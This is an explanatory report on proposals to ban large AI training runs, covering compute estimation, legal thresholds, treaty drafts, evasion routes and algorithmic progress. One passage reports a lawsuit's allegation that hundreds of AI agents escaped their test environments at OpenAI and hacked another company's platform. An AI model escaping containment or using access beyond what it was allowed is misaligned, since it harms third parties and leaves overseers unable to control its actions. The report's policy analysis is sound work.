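# Banning large AI training runs to prevent powerful AI, and the growth this would forgo

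## What is a large training run, and who wants to stop them?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Chips process a very large amount of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. The most capable models have come from the largest runs, which use tens of thousands of specialised chips or more for months. Some researchers and campaign groups want governments to ban runs above a fixed size. They argue that without such runs, nobody could build AI capable enough to escape human control or to help a small group kill huge numbers of people. They add that these runs need so much money and hardware that a government could find and stop them.

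Whether supporters of a ban are right depends on whether it would work and what benefits it would forgo. A ban that worked perfectly could still be a mistake if the AI it prevented would have been mostly safe and would have made people much richer and healthier. But if the danger were great enough, a ban could be worth having even if some developers evaded it and it delayed powerful AI by only a few years.

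### Training, post-training and inference

A developer starts with pre-training. It gathers a huge amount of text and other data, much of it from the public internet, and has the model repeatedly predict pieces of that data, correcting the parameters after each error. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. In post-training, the developer trains this model further, on narrower data or with rewards for good answers, so that it learns to follow instructions, use tools and work through long problems. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or do a job.

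A single inference takes far less computation than a training run. But hundreds of millions of people use a popular model, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, puts the total inference computation for a widely used system as much as several orders of magnitude above the training total. The same article describes post-training as using far less computation than pre-training. That was fair for the models of 2023 but is now outdated. In 2025, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, at the scale of pre-training for its model Grok 4.

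A ban on large training runs would still allow inference. People could keep using every model that existed when the ban began and keep finding better ways to use it.

### How to measure a run

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, it performs. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The similar term FLOP/s refers to a chip's speed in operations per second. Training totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as much.

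A developer can count its own operations. Outsiders usually have to estimate them, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from the research institute that keeps the main public database of AI models, sets out how. The most direct way is to multiply four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for each other.

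Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to running 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day. A V100 performs at most 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch assumed 30 percent utilisation. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The utilisation rate is uncertain, and assuming 50 percent instead would raise the estimate by two thirds, to 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

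When the developer has published the model's design, Epoch AI prefers to count operations directly, because this avoids guessing how much of the hardware's capacity the run used. A typical language model needs about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Two are for the pass in which the model makes its prediction, and four are for the pass that works out how to correct it. When a developer has disclosed almost nothing, researchers can only infer the size of the run by comparing the model's test scores with those of models of known size. These estimates assume that compute improves test scores, so they cannot be used as evidence for it, and Epoch warns researchers to leave them out of studies of that question.

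These estimates can be far off. Epoch gives each one a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. The range is a factor of three either way for "confident" estimates, ten for "likely" ones, and about 31 for "speculative" ones. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports of the model's hardware and training time.

Sources also differ on what to count. Epoch AI's guide records fine-tuning, a form of post-training, in a separate column, whereas Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which charts the same database, describes the total as pre-training plus fine-tuning. Most published figures cover only the final pre-training run and leave out the trial runs before it. The definition matters for a ban because a developer facing a limit on pre-training alone could stop just short of it and do the rest of the training as post-training.

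### Why developers keep making them bigger

Larger runs have tended to give better models, and the improvement has been regular enough to predict. Researchers measure a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions on data it has not seen. They have found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises, approximately

loss ≈ a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute and a and b are constants that they fit to smaller runs. On such a curve each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same percentage. These regularities are called scaling laws. They hold only if the developer enlarges the model and its supply of data along with the compute, so a shortage of good data could break the pattern even where chips are plentiful.

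Useful or dangerous abilities are much harder to predict than loss, though they are what people care about. Smaller versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored almost zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that gives credit only for exactly right answers makes steady progress look sudden. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* answers, reasonably, that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

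On either view, regulators designing a ban could use compute to estimate a model's general capability reasonably well, but not to predict reliably when a particular ability will appear. Their estimates would also need updating, because better methods keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires.

### The largest runs today

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute on record. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch's database in December 2026, puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10^15 calculations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need roughly nine months to do that many.

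A larger run than this may well have taken place. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, and many of those are among the newest leading models.

Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. The largest publicly known runs have lately grown more slowly. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the record has not quite doubled in fourteen months, while the trend would have multiplied it by six. Developers may have moved compute from single runs into experiments and inference, or the biggest runs may be missing from the data. Errors in the two estimates could also explain much of the gap.

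Costs are easier to bound. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million at rental prices of around two dollars an hour. A second calculation, based on the purchase price of the chips and the electricity, gave the same figure. At Grok 4's cost per operation, GPT-6 Astra's training run would have cost a little over $900 million, but the actual cost was probably lower because newer chips do more work per dollar. Using Epoch's data to July 2026, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times what GPT-4 did in 2023. Costs therefore about doubled each year, slightly slower than the 2.4-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found in 2024, when it projected runs costing more than a billion dollars by 2027.

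These figures cover only the final run. A developer also spends money on researchers, failed experiments, and serving its customers. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A ban would therefore forbid a fairly small part of the industry's spending, but each new generation of products has depended on that part.

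### Thresholds that trigger duties, and thresholds that prohibit

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some legal consequence follows. Several governments have adopted one, and in every case so far the consequence has been a duty.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That total includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, starts at 10^26 FLOP. It requires developers to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and the largest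 firms must also publish a safety framework. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, signed in December 2025, places comparable duties on large developers. None of the three laws forbids a run because of its size. GPT-6 Astra was a lawful product, although its training compute was about 94 times the European threshold and nine times the Californian one.

The United States has less regulation at the federal level. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, which triggered a reporting requirement. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, and Congress has so far not regulated AI.

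The case for using compute is mostly administrative. A developer can estimate the figure before a run starts, a regulator can check it afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. But *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends a threshold only as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and says it should be possible to update. The caution makes sense because compute tracks danger only loosely. Requiring tests of a harmless model takes some of the developer's time and money, while prohibiting it deprives everyone of the model. Neither rule catches a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold. Supporters of a ban accept the cruder rule because they doubt that anyone can examine a sufficiently capable model and tell whether it is safe. One proposed international agreement would accordingly prohibit runs above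 10^24 FLOP, about a nine-hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated total.

### The demand for a halt

The demand first reached a wide audience in March 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Thousands of people signed, including prominent AI researchers, but no leading laboratory stopped.

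In October 2025 the same institute published a short statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely, and strong public support for doing it. This went further than the earlier letter, which called for a pause with a stated minimum length. The ban would end only if both conditions were met, which may never happen.

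A lawsuit in September 2026 accused leading AI companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reported. If that theory succeeds, companies that want to slow down together will need a government to require them to.

On 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, made the opposite complaint when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by alleging that in July hundreds of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to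 freeze new models* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems, in violation of a California statute on unfair business practices. They also warn of a permanent loss of human control. President Trump, who favours rapid development to stay ahead of China, has encouraged the companies to police themselves, but the Democrats who won Congress that month want regulation.

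EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the order the plaintiffs want, which would bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems and bar AI systems from directing research into such systems on their own. A judge enforcing that order would have to decide whether a new model was more capable than the old ones, and some abilities can't be known until the model exists. A compute limit replaces that judgement with a number, measured in FLOP, that the developer can calculate before the run begins.

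## How would a ban keep powerful AI from being built?

A limit on compute, unlike a limit on abilities, can apply before a model exists. Supporters of a ban base their case on this and on the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of chips, while running it takes only a few.

### Why restrict training and not use

A ban could prohibit dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or doing AI research without human help, instead of limiting training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has written the most detailed proposal for a ban, and it would prefer to limit abilities. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the proposal limits compute because testing for an ability requires a finished model, and by then it may be too late to contain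 the model.

Scaling laws do not solve this problem, because they predict a model's loss rather than its particular abilities. They also assume that training methods and data stay the same, but both are improving fast. MIRI therefore accepts compute as a rougher guide that is available in time to act. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had made the same choice for ordinary regulation in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024).

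A government looking for very large training runs can concentrate on a small number of big facilities. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Chips in training also have to exchange data much faster than chips that are answering questions, which favours putting them in one place. To stop people from using a finished model, a government would have to watch small clusters as well.

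A finished model is also easy to copy. It consists mainly of its parameters, or weights. Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly published models at about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training creates many copies, because the developer runs many instances on different chips and saves checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) as it goes. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove this to a rival government, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

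MIRI's plan lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips without monitoring. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have 1.28 terabytes, enough to load a one-terabyte model. If a dangerous model of that size leaked, people could run it on the hardware the plan permits.

Research on controlling inference gives Barnett some support. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty methods of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models. Fifteen already had a basis in commercial technology, but Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

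The argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only a few chips. Replacing the research staff of an AI company would probably take many copies of a model running at once. Barnett accepts that such heavy inference may be possible only on large clusters that governments would already be monitoring. The monitors would have to tell forbidden research from ordinary work, which is harder than telling training from inference.

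Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a dangerous one, or if someone could modify it to do so. Under that definition, governments would have to stop AI development well before superintelligence, and nobody has a reliable test for when a model meets the definition.

### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty based on this reasoning. The treaty is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can pursue it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto, and a technical body would administer the rules.

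The draft agreement's central rule prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Post-training is limited to 10^23 FLOP, and all further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so people could adapt existing models but not put them through another large run.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission. The developer has to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing before it starts. The developer may use only training methods on an approved list, and the technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't need permission.

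A more lenient version of these terms appears in *Article IV* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In that version, a training run is approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, though the authority can extend the deadline as often as it likes. This default could determine how much medium-sized research survives, since under the stricter draft either superpower can block a run by doing nothing.

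The technical body may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considers safe. The exemptions can cover training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

The coalition would need to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Within 120 days, governments would have to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

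The agreement restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better training methods would weaken a limit on compute alone. The restrictions also cover methods for spreading a training run across scattered sites and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is usually a mistake, but they see no other way to make the halt last.

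Existing models would remain in use. By mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 whose training had taken more than 10^24 FLOP.

### Why the limit is so low

The limit is far below today's largest training runs, and below the compute used for some 2025 models that were already some way behind the frontier. MIRI puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released openly, at about 5 × 10^24. It estimates that a run at the limit would cost about a million dollars, which is consistent with Grok 4's cost per operation.

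MIRI does not think models of this size are dangerous. It chose the limit because its researchers believe nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other dangerous system. They compare this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake. They also expected an agreement to take a year or two to come into force, by which time better methods would produce more capable models with 10^24 FLOP. They thought the best models of 2025 might already be close to some dangerous abilities, since AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons.

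The same ignorance makes it impossible to show that 10^24 FLOP is low enough. MIRI admits this and calls its thresholds a gamble. It is betting that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins, or with 10^22 FLOP, out of sight of the monitors, using methods discovered illegally afterwards.

Scher and colleagues point out that earlier treaties also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison is imperfect, because MIRI's agreement would allow existing models to stay in use.

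### What sixteen chips can do in two years

MIRI intends the cluster rule and the compute limit to work together. If the largest unmonitored cluster would need years to reach the limit, few people will try. MIRI calculates that such a cluster, with 16 H100s, would take 730 days to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP.

This assumes that the chips use an 8-bit number format called FP8 and reach 50 percent of their peak speed. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion FP8 operations a second, twice its speed in the 16-bit format that the agreement uses to define the capacity of a chip. The sum is then:

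16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 730 days

These assumptions are optimistic about what an evader could achieve. With 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the run would take four years. Even at the faster speed, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take almost 1,900 years.

The other thresholds get much less protection. The same 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so their owner could easily carry out a run that the agreement requires them to declare, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The chips would reach the 10^23 limit on post-training in 73 days, so someone with 16 H100s and a copy of a strong open model could break the post-training ban without owning a cluster large enough to require registration.

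A prohibited run can also be small. At the speed MIRI assumes, about 390 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, far fewer than the 10,000 or 100,000 chips in Barnett's argument. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find in *How to Catch a GPU* that hidden facilities become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100s. MIRI's low limit provides a margin of safety against unexpected abilities but makes prohibited runs harder for inspectors to find.

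### An earlier treaty draft and a higher cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had proposed the same limit of 10^24 FLOP two years earlier, along with regulation of everything above 10^21 FLOP. The draft treaty also prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they need. States would review the limit at least once a year, because dangerous systems are expected to need less compute over time.

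Miotti's draft is stricter than MIRI's about existing models because it prohibits possessing or using a system above the limit, as well as developing one. This would deal with existing models that are dangerous, but it has become much less practical since 2023. Hundreds of millions of people would lose products they use. Developers have also published the weights of many models above 10^24 FLOP, and no government could recall every copy. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using those models, so they restrict only further training.

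The two drafts also count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, so on a literal reading a run in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic would hardly count toward the limit. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would set the limit a thousand times higher. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes capping the total compute behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and the rate of inference at 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Aguirre equates the lower speed with about 1,000 H100s, so the cap corresponds to about 100,000 of them running a single system. The speed cap would restrain people from running a legally trained model extremely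 fast or as a very large number of connected copies, which a limit on training cannot do.

Aguirre also counts more of the compute behind a model. In the full paper, *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised), a model's total includes the compute used to fine-tune it and prepare its data. If the developer trained it on the outputs of a larger model, a technique called distillation, the total also includes the compute used to train the larger model. Discarded trial runs are not counted.

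The cap Aguirre set in 2025 was higher than the training compute of any model that existed then. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is now estimated at 94 percent of the cap, and may already exceed it under Aguirre's broader accounting. The cap would therefore stop developers from using much more training compute than they already do.

Aguirre accepts that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption unless the cap is quite low. The caps are mainly meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. For less extreme systems, Aguirre relies on licensing and on strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Scher and colleagues want a limit low enough to stop developers well short of superintelligence. Nobody yet knows how to make a safe superintelligence, so they do not trust regulators to recognise one.

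Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in several recent proposals, including *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and colleagues. The table also includes Miotti's earlier draft.

| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Regulates or monitors training above | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | None |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 FLOP | None fixed; monitors clusters above 16 H100s |
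| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

Supporters of a ban therefore disagree by a factor of a thousand about how large a training run it should allow, and Miotti's own proposed limit rose by that much in two years. At Grok 4's cost per operation, the lowest limit would block runs costing more than about $1 million, while the highest would block only those costing more than about $1 billion.

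### What a cap leaves open

Existing legal thresholds don't count inference, as Ansari notes, and neither do MIRI's limits on FLOP. Yet models often do better when they reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference. Ord's numbers are illustrative, and he adds that the gains level off unless researchers find ways to use the extra computation. A GPT-4-level model, for example, might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase.

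GPT-6 Astra would still be available under MIRI's plan, so people would start from a much stronger model than the one in Ord's example. Nobody knows how much extra inference could improve it. The research restrictions would slow the search for better ways to use inference, and the heaviest use would have to happen in monitored data centres. But the plan sets no limit on how much inference a permitted user may buy.

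Inference can also feed back into training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference that improves a model's answers to customers from inference used for training inside the laboratory. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by MIRI researchers, examines a similar pair of uses. The laboratory use is the more serious problem for a ban because it produces a better model. A developer could have a powerful existing model work through difficult problems at great expense, then train a new model on the solutions.

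MIRI's limit may not count the computation used to produce those solutions, because its draft defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters, and generating data in advance does not do that. Aguirre's accounting would include this computation. MIRI relies instead on inspectors, who would see the data for any declared run above 10^22 FLOP and could reject the method.

MIRI's post-training limit would restrict some models much more than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1 percent of pre-training compute. The limit would allow about 0.01 percent for GPT-6 Astra, enough only for light changes, and about 2 percent for gpt-oss-120B, enough for ordinary fine-tuning. The draft's definitions also contain no rule for adding up successive post-training runs on the same model, so a developer could try to split a large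 job into several smaller runs, and inspectors would have to notice.

People could also make existing models more useful without any more training, by writing software that gives them tools, memory and a way to break up long tasks. Ansari argues that much of an AI agent's capability now comes from such software.

The most important gap in a training ban is that it leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues allow this because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference alone. Barnett still assumed in August 2026 that existing systems were not catastrophically dangerous, and GPT-6 Astra came out the following month. If that assumption is false when an agreement begins, a limit on training will leave a dangerous system in use, and governments will need the inference controls that the plan was meant to avoid.

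### The cost of setting the limit too low or too high

If the limit is too high, a single legal run could produce a dangerous model, and nobody could be sure of getting rid of it afterwards. If the limit is too low, people lose useful systems, and MIRI acknowledges that this loss could be large, but governments can raise the limit later. This is a good reason for setting the limit low when nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model.

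The argument for a cautious limit doesn't establish how low the limit should be, because the same reasoning would support 10^23 or 10^22 FLOP. MIRI stops at 10^24 because its researchers expect models of that size to be safe with current methods, and because it wants to avoid restricting hobbyists and computing unrelated to AI. Governments also can't fully undo the harm of a low limit, since raising it later doesn't help people who needed a treatment or a product in the meantime.

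A limit of 10^24 FLOP would change the industry far more than one of 10^27. Under the lower limit, most new general-purpose models would be weaker than the ones people already had, so developers would have little reason to train them. Large models for medicine or driving would depend on exceptions, which either the United States or China could veto. Under the higher limit, companies could keep training models about as large as today's, and only the richest developers could afford to break the rule. But it would not prevent a dangerous system from being built if training one took only 10^26 FLOP.

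Correcting a mistake might also be harder than MIRI suggests. Under its draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it. Either government could therefore keep a limit that was too low, perhaps to hold back the other's industry, or one that was too high, even as better methods made each permitted run more powerful.

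## How long would a compute limit hold as training gets cheaper?

A compute limit stays fixed until somebody changes it, while the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though much of it comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. If developers halve the compute that a capability needs, a limit of 10^24 FLOP allows what a limit of 2 × 10^24 would have allowed before. Eventually a legal run could match the best model that existed when the ban began, and later runs could surpass it. Supporters of a ban accept this, but there is disagreement about how long it would take and whether the ban itself would slow it down.

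### How fast the requirement has been falling

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch used the scores of older GPT models to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it. By that estimate, the compute needed to reach the newer model's score fell by a factor of between two and five per year.

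The best-known estimate, published in 2024 by Epoch AI researchers and others, is that pre-training becomes about three times more efficient each year. They fitted an equation to several hundred language models from 2012 to 2023. It predicts a model's loss from its size and amount of training data, with each parameter and token counting for more every year. The fit implied that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient over the period. But the equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, which they don't. According to Epoch AI, correcting for this could make the growth rate much faster or as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the estimate's 95 percent range is 1.5 to 64.

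Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, covered newer models, which owe more of their ability to post-training. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale for 179 models and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

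e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Small errors in k have large effects because k is in the exponent. Using Llama 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of about 20. Across the three generations, estimates of the factor range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The highest figures are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several capability levels, the author fitted a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The required compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold in an average weighted by the author's judgement. The author expected a fall of roughly 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

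Catch-up is the right measure for a ban, because the best models would already exist and developers would be trying to match them with legal runs. But each line rests on only a few models, which can make the estimates wildly wrong. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Over a year, that rate would imply a 240-million-fold reduction. Developers may also have tuned the later models to the benchmarks.

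Two groups trained models themselves instead of comparing other people's, and both found slower progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested well-known improvements on small language models. Together, these made training only 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced. But the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, this trend implies a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. Most of that gain came from the Transformer and the later discovery that developers should enlarge the data in step with the model.

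Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined a typical model recipe and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better recipes cut it by 3.7. Overall, the requirement fell 1.57-fold a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's limit, and they warn that some improvements only help bigger models. They also left out synthetic data and data written by experts.

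The estimates therefore differ partly because they measure different things. The low ones cover pre-training in small experiments, while the high ones include post-training and focus on the most efficient models. Published guesses for the whole field tend to fall in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses two- to sixfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's best guess for all training, including post-training, is tenfold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50, though the researcher who made it says it might change from day to day.

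### When a legal run could match today's best model

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP today, the limit is L, and the requirement falls by a factor of a each year. A run at the limit can produce that capability after

t = ln(C ÷ L) ÷ ln(a) years

GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, 940 times MIRI's limit of 10^24, and the natural logarithm of 940 is about 6.85.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Years until 10^24 FLOP could match GPT-6 Astra |
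|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small experiments | 1.57-fold | 15.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 9.2 |
| Epoch AI researchers and others, 2024 | 3-fold | 6.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 3.8 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2.5 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.7 |

The starting figure matters much less than the rate. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts one leading 2026 model at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Starting from that figure would add less than four months at the threefold rate.

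The choice of limit matters more. MIRI's limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP, so it would hold until the compute requirement had fallen a further thousandfold. That adds 6.3 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, three years if it falls tenfold and 1.7 years if it falls sixtyfold.

The limit would hold until legal runs could produce a model dangerous enough to cause a disaster. None of these dates marks that point, because GPT-6 Astra would still be in use and a legal model that only matched it would add little danger. If a dangerous enough model would take, say, 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, the limit would hold for 8.4 years at the threefold rate and four years at the tenfold rate.

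The calculation also assumes that progress would continue under a ban as it has without one. Researchers would lose access to very large runs, and it isn't obvious how much progress depends on those runs.

### How much compute better methods take to find

Barnett (2025) tried to measure this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. The paper lists 36 improvements to pre-training used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original publication and noted the combined speed of the chips, where the publication gave enough detail.

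The compute used to develop these improvements varies enormously. The experiments that introduced the Transformer in 2017 took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Those for multi-token prediction, a 2024 method in which a model learns to predict several tokens at once, took nearly 4 × 10^23. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations. Most of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Developing one method for dividing training among chips, for example, took the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

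Excluding the negligible cases, the compute behind each improvement grew 2.53-fold a year, and hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year. Computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth.

Barnett then asked which improvements researchers could still have made under a compute cap. About half would have remained possible if nobody could have used more operations than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019. The same is true for a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

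MIRI's compute limits are much looser than either cap. None of the 36 improvements took as much as 10^24 FLOP, even with all the experiments added together, and 24 of them took less than 10^22 FLOP, the level below which MIRI's draft requires no permission. The draft's compute limits would have prevented none of this work, and only its separate restrictions on research could have.

Barnett's figures may understate how much compute research needs. They include only published successes, so they omit the compute used in failed experiments. They usually count only the compute used for a method's first publication, although showing that the method still works in a large model can take far more. They also cover only pre-training and leave out closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. But researchers with little compute would use it more carefully, so a cap might block fewer ideas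 than Barnett's figures suggest.

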